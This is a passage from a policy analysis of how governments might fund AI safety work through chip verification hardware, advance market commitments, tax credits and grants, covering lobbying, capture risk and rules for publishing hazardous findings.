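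The third candidate is tamper-resistant hardware that would let countries or companies verify how others use AI chips. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding a secure mechanism to advanced chips that could check compliance with an agreement, such as one on how developers may train AI, without exposing confidential data. Anyone could inspect the design, and it would have to withstand attacks by governments.

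Quantity matters a great deal here, because a country with the mechanism on only half of its chips could use the other half to break the agreement. Manufacturers would also face a hold-up problem, since they would have to redesign their chips before knowing what governments would pay. In both respects, the hardware is more like a vaccine than the other two candidates are.

However, the hardware is still far from market. Officials can list the functions they want, but it is hard to test whether a chip would resist an intelligence agency, because a better-funded team may succeed where a hired one failed. The main customers would be governments that had signed an agreement worth verifying, and no such agreement on frontier AI exists. Data centres might pay something for a way to prove that nobody has altered the work they host. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based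 Verification* describes this use and recommends a public research programme, which is push funding. A government could sensibly pay for prototypes first and promise to buy chips once a prototype has survived serious attacks. A premium of $500 on each of 100,000 chips, for example, would cost $50 million.

### A sample contract for evaluations

Suppose users will pay at most £20,000 for an evaluation. A start-up needs £2 million to develop its methods and build a secure facility, and each evaluation then costs it £18,000. If it sells 50 a year for five years, it earns £5 million and spends £6.5 million, so it never starts. A government could offer the following terms.

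| Term | Contract |
|---|---|
| Product | An independent evaluation of an AI system that a hospital, bank or public body plans to use |
| Quantity | Up to 400 a year for five years, shared among suppliers according to how many each promises |
| User's payment | £20,000, which suppliers may not raise |
| Government top-up | £30,000 on each of the first 30% of the evaluations a supplier promises |
| Entry test | A public laboratory hides faults in 20 of 40 sample systems, and the supplier must find at least 17 with no more than two false alarms |
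| Renewal | Suppliers retake the test every year with new faults, but the price and the pass mark stay the same |
| Minimum demand | If users order fewer than 200 a year in total, the government orders the rest for its own systems |

The start-up that promises 50 evaluations a year would receive the top-up on 75 of its 250 evaluations, worth £2.25 million. That would turn its loss of £1.5 million into a profit of £750,000. After the top-up ended, it would still earn £2,000 on each evaluation and so have a reason to continue. If demand were half what was expected, it would do 125 evaluations and still make a profit of £500,000.

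The top-ups would cost the government £18 million. If no outside user ordered anything, it would also have to buy 1,000 evaluations for £20 million. This guarantee could be expensive, but Gavi's experience with forecasts suggests that suppliers would not believe a prediction of demand without it.

The test would exclude most weak suppliers. A supplier that finds 70% of faults on average would have about an 11% chance of finding at least 17 out of 20, while one that finds 95% would almost always succeed. Changing the faults every year keeps the specification current without letting officials cut the price after companies have invested.

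Users, such as a hospital that has already decided to adopt a chatbot, may want an evaluator who will approve it quickly. The laboratory should therefore assign the evaluators, and their fee should not depend on the verdict. The hospital's £20,000 suggests that it wants the evaluation, although it may only want the certificate.

### How far the proposals have gone

In April 2026 Arbel proposed an "AI Safety Charter", citing Warp Speed as a model. Companies that showed leadership in safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. He calls this a market guarantee, but it specifies no product, price or quantity, so a company could not borrow against it as it might against a contract for 250 evaluations. The charter could still influence developers that want government business, but it would reward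 a company's general record rather than pay for any particular safety method.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo also proposes that agencies favor interpretable AI systems by counting a poor understanding of a model as part of its cost. If officials added 20% to a £10 million bid for an opaque system, it would lose to an £11 million bid for a transparent one. But without an agreed measure, the 20% would be a guess, and the memo says that systems are currently difficult to rank. A reader's comment on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that is considering an AMC for "AI safety credits" and looking for collaborators. None of these ideas seems to have produced a contract by December 2026.

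Britain has used an AMC to buy AI chips. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that in November 2025 the government promised to be the first customer for £100 million of chips from British start-ups, provided the chips met set performance standards. By June 2026 the commitment had grown to £150 million, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. In December 2026 the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose systems will go into a national research supercomputer, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). The contracts came about a year after the first promise. A safety product would probably take longer, because chips are fairly easy to specify (engineers can measure their speed and power use) and the government needs a supercomputer anyway.

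A separate £100 million British scheme is more relevant to safety because one of its first four competitions is for the security of AI agents, as Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026) reports. It is for products that are past early research but still need testing and customers. This seems more like a staged grant than an AMC, though it could lead to one if the government promised to buy any product that passed testing.

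Evaluations for hospitals and banks could follow the example of the chips, because companies already know roughly how to do them and mainly lack buyers. An AMC would be a mistake for a method that nobody has invented, since officials would have to keep their promise even if research showed they had specified the wrong thing.

An advance market commitment would also work badly for a tool that only frontier developers can use. Suppose there are ten of them and the tool costs £20 million to develop. The government could offer the inventor £2 million for each developer that adopts it, but the inventor would lose money if even one refused. Any of the ten could demand changes that suit its own business, or build its own version instead. A government that wanted all ten to use the tool would do better to fund its development with a grant and then require them to use it.

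## Lobbying and capture under each instrument

Developers that can refuse to adopt a safety tool can also lobby over how the government pays for it. Capture usually happens because a few organisations gain a lot from a small rule change while everyone else loses too little to notice, and it seldom requires bribery.

If a safety credit costs $100 million a year and five developers share it equally, each gains $20 million, while 150 million taxpayers pay about 67 cents each. A developer could sensibly spend $1 million a year defending the credit, but no taxpayer would spend an afternoon opposing it. If the same money went to 200 research teams as grants, each would get $500,000 and could afford very little lobbying. A team that campaigned for a bigger programme would also mostly benefit the other 199, so it would do better to lobby for a grant earmarked for itself.

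### The campaign for research expensing

The best recent example of tax lobbying concerns a deduction rather than a credit. To help pay for its 2017 corporate tax cut, Congress ended the immediate deduction of research costs, starting in 2022. Businesses campaigned for more than three years to restore it.

In March 2022 the chief executives of Intel, AT&T, 3M and 33 other corporations wrote to congressional leaders, according to Roll Call's *Major corporations make last-ditch push for R&D tax break* (2022). Both parties were sympathetic, and a temporary fix looked cheap. By official estimates, letting companies deduct R&D costs immediately until the end of 2025 would save them $125 billion by then but cost the government only $4 billion over ten years, because a company that deducts a cost early cannot deduct it again later.

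A permanent change was much more expensive. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to restore expensing until 2030, and the Senate's finance committee then proposed making it permanent (Cooley, *Senate Changes to Proposed Legislation Would Permit Immediate Deduction of Domestic R&E*, 2025). The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the Republican expensing plan would cost $141.5 billion over ten years. The permanent version became law that July.

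*Warren slams defense contractors over tax lobbying* (Defense News, 2023) gives figures for four of the companies that campaigned for the tax break. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Chris Deluzio, who opposed it, compiled the figures.

| Company | Lobbying, January–March 2023 | Tax it expected to recover for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | $4.3 million | $1 billion |
| Lockheed Martin | $3.5 million | $500 million |
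| RTX | $3.1 million | $2 billion |
| General Dynamics | $3.0 million | Not disclosed |

The figures in both columns are probably too high. Warren and Deluzio attribute all the lobbying to the research deduction, but weapons makers lobby about many other things. In the next quarter, these companies paid outside firms $37,500 to $60,000 per contract for tax lobbying. The companies would also have received most of the deductions eventually. Getting $2 billion two years early is worth about $190 million at 5% interest, although that is still about 60 times what RTX spent on lobbying in the quarter.

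Lobbying increased again when Congress started work on the 2025 law. *First-Quarter Tax Lobbying Explodes as Reconciliation Package Looms* (Reilly, 2025) reports more than 300 new registrations for tax lobbying in three months, over three times as many as a year earlier. *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) calculates that the law's backdated deductions saved Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla $13.8 billion in 2025.

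Lobbying was not the only reason for the change. Companies had campaigned hard in 2022 and 2023 without success, and they had a reasonable economic argument. *Tech industry warns investment pledges hinge on research tax break* (Indianapolis Business Journal) reports that American research spending had been growing by more than 6.5% a year, but grew by only 3.5% in 2022 and fell in 2023. Small companies also won retroactive relief. In *R&D Expensing's Return Proves Small Businesses Have Influence* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), a tax adviser credits this relief to their own lobbying. It is stronger evidence of influence than expensing itself, because the economic argument does not apply to finished research.

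### Lobbying after the vote

Companies kept lobbying after the law passed. Large corporations must pay a minimum tax of 15% on the profits they report to shareholders, and the backdated deductions were big enough to trigger it for some of them. Industry groups asked the Treasury for an exemption. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Treasury Should Reject Lobbying Efforts to Further Weaken Corporate Minimum Tax* objected that Congress had exempted some fossil-fuel costs from the minimum tax but not these deductions.

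In early 2026 the IRS issued a notice that gave the companies most of what they wanted, as Accounting Today's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost from Trump deduction* reports. Meta had expected the minimum tax to reduce its savings by about $16 billion, and Wamhoff and Gardner think the company may now keep most of that. Congress did not vote on the change. A future administration could withdraw the notice, but companies would lobby against that too.

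A safety credit would be open to the same kind of lobbying, because Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes leaving the definitions to the Treasury and the IRS. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year making its chatbot more reliable. Few people except tax lawyers would read the officials' decision on whether this counts as research on robustness, one of the eight qualifying areas. If it does, a 25% credit would give the developer $50 million a year.

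A broad definition also attracts political support. Wamhoff and Gardner found a brewery, a sausage business and a maker of casino games among the companies that wanted research expensing. ARI's eight areas would likewise give companies that sell privacy software or bias audits a reason to support the credit. Their support might help the credit pass Congress, but they would oppose concentrating the money on severe risks.

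### What AI companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*.

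These totals cover regulation, government contracts and much else. Lobbyists must list the specific issues they worked on, but they report a single sum for all of them, so nobody can tell how much was spent on tax lobbying. Cunningham (2025) studies why some tax lobbyists comply better than others with the rule on naming issues.

AI companies spend little on lobbying compared with what a tax credit could be worth to them. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend about $30 million a year. A 25% credit would pay that much to a single developer with $120 million of qualifying research. AI companies sometimes lobby against each other over regulation, but they would all gain from a generous definition of safety research.

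### Earmarks and political influence on grants

An earmark is a line in a spending bill that gives money to a named recipient without competition or peer review. American universities discovered earmarks in the late 1970s, when the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists to help get money for a nutrition centre. The lobbyists then sold the same service to other universities. Academic earmarks grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to about $2 billion in 2003, when 716 institutions received them. That was just over a tenth of federal spending on academic research, according to figures in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

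Earmarks are useful for studying lobbying because the law states exactly how much each university gets. de Figueiredo and Silverman (2002), in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, compared these sums with what universities spent on lobbying. A university gained almost nothing from lobbying unless its senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee, which divides up federal money. The average lobbying university received $11 to $17 for each dollar it spent if it had a senator on the Senate committee, and $20 to $36 if it had a representative on the House committee.

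De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) estimate that a 10% increase in a university's lobbying brought it 2.8% more earmarked money if its House member sat on the Appropriations Committee, and 3.5% more if its senator sat on the Senate equivalent. If a university in the first group spends $100,000 on lobbying and receives $2 million in earmarks, another $10,000 of lobbying would bring in about $56,000. That return of $5.60 per dollar is much lower than the university's average of $20, but still very profitable.

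Leading research universities were less likely than others to receive earmarks, probably because they did well in ordinary competitions. Defenders of earmarks argue that peer review favours a few elite universities and safe ideas. The evidence on peer review partly supports the complaint about safe ideas, but sitting on a spending committee doesn't help a legislator judge which unusual ideas are good.

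Peer review reduces political influence but does not remove it. *Political influence behind the veil of peer review* (Hegde 2008) studied all the grants the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded to outside institutions between 1984 and 2003. Each additional member on the House subcommittee that oversees NIH's budget was associated with 5.9% more money for the institutions in that member's state. The increase was 8.8% for state universities and 10.3% for small businesses.

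Members of the House subcommittee urged NIH to support particular diseases and lines of research, rather than naming recipients in the subcommittee's reports. Hegde argues that they chose topics that institutions in their states were likely to study. The extra money went mainly to fields in which those institutions were relatively weak. He attributes about $0.9 billion of the $20 billion in grants in 2003, roughly 5%, to this influence. In a related article summarised by SSTI, Hegde and David Mowery stop short of claiming that the influence made research less efficient. Some of the neglected fields may have deserved more money.

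A legislator whose state has a strong cybersecurity department could influence safety grants in the same way, by asking the agency to prioritize "AI and cyber resilience". Reviewers would still choose the best proposals, but fewer of them would be about controlling advanced models.

### Companies that fund the Alignment Project

Donors can also influence a grant programme. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud-computing business all support Britain's Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million fund and would pay for 12 average grants.

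OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets the AI Security Institute fund more of the projects that experts have already reviewed. The timing supports this. Applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI's gift became public the following February, so the company probably had little chance to shape the first call. The timing is less reassuring about Anthropic and Amazon, because the call for applications already listed them as supporters.

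The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a two-stage review with a final panel that excludes the applicants' sponsors, which offers some protection against capture. But AISI's introduction to the project says that expert advisers will "guide the direction and research focus" and gives no rule on conflicts of interest. AISI may well have such a rule, and would need one because the advisers include a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

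The call for applications also says partners may consider funding larger projects. This could be a good way to pay for expensive work, but it could let a developer choose a project that suits its own plans. AISI should publish which partner paid for each grant and whether that partner had any say in choosing the project.

A donor can influence a grant programme without rejecting any proposals, by shaping ideas about which research outsiders should do. OpenAI says that frontier companies are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can contribute theory and new concepts. This division of labour is often sensible, but if a grant programme adopted it completely, outsiders would rarely test the donors' own models. The Alignment Project funds a lot of theory, but it published its research agenda before OpenAI joined, and its staff had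 their own reasons to favour theory.

The bigger danger may come when a programme needs more money, because officials who hope a company will pay for the next round may hesitate to fund a study that could embarrass it. This could happen without any request from the company, so even a complete record of meetings would not reveal it.

### Writing the winning specification

A company that wants to win a prize or an advance market commitment (AMC) has the most to gain from lobbying before the competition starts, while officials are writing the criteria. Suppose a hospital regulator wants a tool that finds faulty AI systems, and two companies already sell one. The table shows how each tool would perform on 1,000 systems, of which 50 are faulty.

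| Tool | Faulty systems found | False alarms | Passes if it must find 85% of faults | Passes if false alarms must stay below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | Yes | No |
| B | 40 of 50 | 10 of 950 | No | Yes |

Either rule determines which company wins the contract, even though it looks like a neutral technical standard. The right choice depends on how much harm missed faults and false alarms cause. Officials may not know this, and the companies that can tell them, A and B, are competing for the contract.

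In the early 2000s, for example, the US Air Force planned to lease 100 refuelling aircraft from Boeing and fitted its requirements to the company's existing 767. The deal collapsed after investigations, and the Air Force official who negotiated it went to prison for discussing a job at Boeing during the negotiations.

The evidence from vaccines is less clear. Pfizer and GSK received most of the money from the pneumococcal AMC, but this does not show that they influenced the specification, which reflected the strains that were killing children in poorer countries. Any specification for a nearly finished product will favour the companies closest to finishing it. Pfizer and GSK's clearest advantage was on price, because only they knew their costs.

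For AI safety, the risk of capture is greatest when a developer helps write a test that its own models or tools already pass. The government would then pay for work the developer had already finished, and an outsider with a better method might fail the test.

### Are credits safer because officials pick no winners?

The table compares the ways in which interested parties can influence each instrument.

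| Instrument | Point of influence | Number of winners | Visibility | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | The definition of qualifying research and the expiry date | Every eligible firm, though large ones get most of the money | The law is public, but claims are confidential | Low, because Congress must usually pass a new law |
| Earmark | One line in a spending bill | One per earmark | High for anyone who reads the bill | High, because the recipient must ask again next year |
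| Peer-reviewed grants | The list of topics and the choice of reviewers | Dozens or hundreds | Awards are public, but scores usually are not | Fairly high, because the next call can change the topics |
| Prize | The winning criterion | One or a few | The criterion is public, but only experts may notice a bias | High before the contest opens, low afterwards |
| AMC | The specification and the price | A few suppliers | The specification is public, but suppliers' costs may not be | Very low, because the promise must bind the government |

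Supporters of tax credits often argue that the credits are safer from capture because officials do not choose who gets the money. This is largely true of a credit for all research, since an official cannot favour a friend's company and a senator cannot easily send the money to one university.

A safety credit requires officials to decide what counts as safety, and that decision affects every claim for years. Suppose a government spends $100 million on grants and political influence shifts 5% of it, as Hegde found at NIH. About $5 million goes to different researchers, who still have to pass peer review. A $100 million credit would do worse if more than 5% of the money claimed were for ordinary product work. The share could easily be higher than that because the boundary between safety and capability research is so unclear.

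Grants are more likely to favour particular people, while tax credits are more likely to favour a whole industry. The second seems the greater danger in AI safety, because the companies that would claim the most credits are also the ones the research is supposed to restrain.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

The simplest protection is to publish who receives the money, how much they get and what they do with it. Grant programmes already do most of this. Congress could require companies to disclose the same information in order to claim a tax credit. Companies would object that rivals could learn their research plans, but publishing the details after a year's delay would largely solve this.

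Expiry dates limit tax credits less than they appear to. *Expiring “Temporary” Taxes* (Chang, 2024) found from share prices that investors had on average expected the research credit's ten extensions between 1996 and 2015. Each expiry also gives lobbyists another chance to ask for better terms. A ten-year safety credit should therefore end unless an independent evaluation finds that it increased safety research, although companies would then be less willing to start long projects near the end of the ten years.

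A fixed budget for a tax credit would give companies a reason to watch each other's claims. Suppose the government caps the credit at $100 million and companies do $400 million of genuine safety research, so each gets 25% of its costs. If another $400 million of product work qualifies, the rate falls to 12.5%. Companies that do mostly genuine research would lose from a loose definition of safety research and might lobby against it. But no company would know its exact rate in advance, which would make the credit a weaker incentive.

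Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the number of experts who can review each proposal, and experts are already scarce. If each reviewer has a conflict with a quarter of the proposals, a programme that wants 12 eligible reviewers for each proposal needs a pool of 16. Reviewers from neighbouring fields can fill some of the places.

Governments could also require corporate donors to commit their money for several years before officials choose the topics, with no right to select projects or withdraw. Some companies would refuse. A ban on developers' donations would be simpler, but losing OpenAI's gift alone would have reduced the number of projects the Alignment Project could fund from 60 to about 48.

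For prizes and AMCs, officials should publish a draft specification and have a public laboratory test it on every existing product that companies submit. If only one passes, they should have to explain why the others fall short. This could add several months, and the laboratory would need fresh test cases for the real competition. Judges and officials who write the criteria should also have to wait a year or two before working for a winner, though this would deter candidates for these roles who hope to work for a developer next.

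## Conditions on publishing and on hazardous findings

Governments can safely publish who received money for safety research, but not always the findings. One of the main arguments for public funding is that everyone can use the results, so funders would normally require publication. But some safety findings also help attackers. Publishing a way around a chatbot's safeguards helps the developer repair them, but also shows everyone else how to bypass them. Other findings could speed up the AI race, for example if a method for finding a model's errors also made training cheaper.

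An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Suppose a cinema employee puts up a sign saying that a side door does not lock. The sign alerts the manager, but until someone mends the lock, it also tells passers-by how to see films for free. The employee could avoid this by telling the manager first and putting up the sign after the repair. The same approach works for a flaw in an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for a flaw in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot repair their copies.

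### What British grants require

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has relaxed the duty to publish that it places on researchers since its first grant scheme. Under *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), researchers owned their results but had to make every reasonable effort to share them with the public. They also had to release any software under an open-source licence, unless otherwise agreed in writing. The standard agreement for the Alignment Project, published by AISI's parent department, DSIT, contains no such duty, though it lets researchers spend grant money on publishing. AISI did ask applicants how they would share their findings, and considered the answers when choosing projects.

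Researchers on the Alignment Project also own their results. The government gets a free, permanent licence to use them in support of other projects, which includes publishing them, passing them on and selling products based on them. This makes sense for ordinary results, because AISI can give a useful tool to other teams even if its inventor has lost interest. But if a result is hazardous, the licence seems to let the government publish material the researchers would rather withhold.

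Neither scheme's terms include a procedure for reviewing hazards, although AISI could have expected some, since its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that they could investigate new threats as well as defences. It also said that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that applicants should check before sharing results. This is flexible, but researchers may have to sign an agreement, usually without being able to negotiate it, before they know what they can publish.

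Other clauses could discourage embarrassing results. Recipients must immediately report any event capable of damaging the department's reputation. The department can stop paying and demand its money back if an employee brings it "into disrepute". The drafters presumably had misconduct in mind, and there is no sign that officials have used these clauses against a finding. But if a team showed that one of AISI's own tests misses dangerous models, a nervous official could call the paper damaging or end the grant, which either side can do with 30 working days' notice. The agreement provides for meetings to settle disputes, but excludes disputes about withheld money or termination, and it offers no independent appeal short of court.

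These terms cover only the projects that the department funds. The project's other funders, including AI developers, may use different agreements. AISI should publish those agreements too, because a developer has more reason than a government to delay a paper about its own models.

### The American rule on fundamental research

The United States has had a much clearer rule since 1985, when the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that wants to keep such work secret must classify it. The agency has to consider whether to do so before making the award and review the question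 periodically afterwards. It cannot impose any other restriction unless a statute allows it.

The directive followed a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology but that open university research had contributed little. That finding may not apply to AI, because someone who reads how to bypass a chatbot's safeguards may need only a laptop to do it, whereas a Soviet engineer who read an American physics paper usually still needed a factory to use it.

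Critics have disagreed about how much the directive protects. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, argued that the directive left the government a loophole. Still, the policy has lasted. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open and promises to reduce unnecessary classification.

For AI safety, the directive's main weakness is that it offers little between full openness and classification. Classifying a project would exclude most foreign researchers and many university staff, which is excessive if a developer only needs two months to repair a flaw. Milder restrictions can also make it harder to include foreign researchers. According to guidance from Stanford, research with limits on sharing its results does not count as fundamental research, so it loses its protection from "deemed export"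 rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A university that let a funder veto papers might therefore need a licence before a foreign student could join the project. An American agency would probably need a new law to gain the power to delay papers.

### What biology shows

Biologists have dealt with this problem for longer than AI researchers have. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, such as preparing for a pandemic, but someone could misuse its results. In 2024 the US government issued a stricter policy on such research and on pathogens that could cause pandemics. In May 2025, the month the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

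The replacement took more than a year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued instructions in May 2025 and again in June, but the final policy did not appear until July 28, 2026, according to the timeline in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Meanwhile, the University of Maine's *DURC and PEPP* reported that the government was revising its policy and had withdrawn one of NIH's notices. A laboratory would find it hard to plan a three-year project under such unsettled rules, though one university's web page cannot show how much research stopped.

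The new US policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and adds review and reporting requirements for the rest of the life sciences. Some projects will also need an independent assessment, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* describes a shift from rules based mainly on lists to rules based on risk. Institutions can easily check whether a pathogen is on a list, but risk-based rules also cover new dangers that a list misses. They require more judgement, so two universities may treat the same experiment differently. AI safety would need risk-based rules, because a list of dangerous methods would soon be out of date.

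It is too early to know how well institutions are complying. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease experts already fear the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. AI safety research has a similar problem, since a team barred from studying attacks on AI models will struggle to design defences.

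The biology rules mainly control which experiments take place, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory even if nobody publishes anything. In most AI safety research, the greater danger is that hazardous findings will spread. Reviewing papers before publication therefore makes more sense than banning whole topics, except for projects that deliberately build dangerous models.

### A disclosure that no grant required

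Companies sometimes withhold hazardous findings even when no funder requires it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

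The US National Security Agency briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Governments can therefore get a second opinion on a finding without publishing it.

The announcement was less orderly. The NSA referred to the discoveries on December 2, the *Financial Times* reported on them the next day, and the companies confirmed them two days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. A plan for withholding a finding should include a joint statement, ready for release if the news leaks.

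The companies do not keep every such finding secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of other weaknesses that affected no system in use. It seems reasonable to publish when nobody is exposed and to wait when many people are. But waiting has limits, because if two companies can make similar discoveries within months of each other, a third group may do so too and may not tell anyone.

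This case was easier than many in AI safety. The companies knew whom to tell, replacement standards already existed, and both companies needed to protect their own systems. They also had little reason for embarrassment, because the weaknesses were not in their products. But if a developer discovers that its main safety method does not work, secrecy protects its sales as well as the public, so outsiders need some way to tell whether it is withholding the finding for safety or for commercial reasons.

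### What each instrument can require

| Instrument | Possible condition | Who can judge the hazard? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | Publish findings, with redactions | A technical agency, if the law names one | The firm can redact trade secrets and call them hazards |
| Grant | Submit risky papers for review before publishing | The funder's experts or outside reviewers | The funder can delay criticism of itself |
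| Prize | Disclose the method to the judges alone | The judges | Judges may work for a rival or for the developer concerned |
| Advance market commitment | Supply the product under licence, with its workings confidential | A public laboratory that tests it | Other researchers cannot check or improve it |

Tax credits are the hardest of these incentives to combine with a rule on hazardous findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a credit with a duty to publish, subject to "appropriate security considerations and redaction protocols", but the proposal does not name anyone to approve redactions. Tax officials can check that a paper exists, but they cannot tell whether a missing page would have helped criminals or only competitors.

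Suppose a developer spends $4 million on a safety method and can claim a 25% credit, worth $1 million, if it publishes the method. If keeping the method secret would bring in $3 million in extra sales, the developer will give up the credit rather than publish everything. If it can decide what to redact, it can publish a vague summary and keep both the credit and the secret. The duty to publish would then work best for findings that the developer does not mind sharing.

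A grant agency can set conditions before the work starts and use the experts it already employs. It can also hold back the last payment until the researchers have published or completed a review. Prize organisers can pay for a dangerous discovery without announcing how it works. They might pay half when the judges have verified it and half when the team publishes or hands over a full report.

A purchaser can let many organisations use a method without publishing how it works. Suppose a start-up has a test for hidden abilities in AI models, and developers could evade the test if they knew how it worked. The government could pay £2 million for a licence that lets every public testing laboratory use the test. AISI's grant agreement already gives the government a similar right at no extra charge, because the government has paid for the research.

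### What restrictions cost

Publication delays harm young academics most. A student who finds a flaw in March and may not publish until October could see another team announce it in June. The agency can keep a dated copy to prove who was first, but the other team will probably still get most of the citations, and perhaps a job the student wanted. Agencies could reduce the harm by letting researchers submit papers for confidential journal review during the hazard check, and by confirming to employers that an unpublished result exists.

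Reviews also take up specialists' time. Suppose a programme of 60 projects produces 240 papers, of which 12 are hazardous. If two experts each spent a day on every paper, the reviews would take 480 working days. If papers were first screened with a short checklist that caught 10 of the 12 hazardous papers and wrongly flagged a tenth of the other 228, the experts would have to read only about 33 papers, which would take 66 days, but they would not review the other two hazardous papers.

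Suppression of findings is the most serious danger, because a finding can be both hazardous and embarrassing. A paper on how to bypass a popular model's safeguards could help criminals, and it would also show that the developer's safety claims were wrong. The developer can honestly ask for publication to be delayed while it repairs the flaw, and then keep finding reasons to extend the delay.

### A workable rule

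A grant programme could publish by default and put a time limit on every exception.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results and code | Six months after the project ends | The researchers |
| Complete a hazard checklist for each paper | One week | The researchers and their contact at the agency |
| Review the papers that the checklist flags | 30 days, after which the researchers may publish | Two experts with no ties to the developer concerned |
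| Delay or redact a hazardous paper | 90 days, renewable once if somebody is working on a repair | The same experts, with written reasons |
| Appeal | 30 days, during the delay | A panel that a national academy appoints |

The longest delay would be about seven months. Computer-security researchers often give companies about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, so the first period should be familiar to developers. The reviewers could consider only the harm that readers might do with the information, not damage to the reputation of the agency, a donor or a developer.

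Some hazards last longer than seven months. Nobody can repair the downloaded copies of a model, and a discovery that speeds up capability research will still do so next year. In these cases, the appeal panel could let researchers publish the main conclusion, such as that a safeguard fails, while indefinitely withholding specific instructions, such as how to defeat it. The panel could review this decision every year.

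A compulsory delay in the United States would conflict with the 1985 directive unless Congress authorised it. An agency could still offer the checklist and expert review as advice. Most researchers would probably follow it, because few want to help criminals.

Agencies should also publish annual counts of the papers they reviewed, delayed and redacted, along with the results of appeals. If they named the developers involved once the delays had ended, outsiders could see whether one company was asking for far more time than the others.
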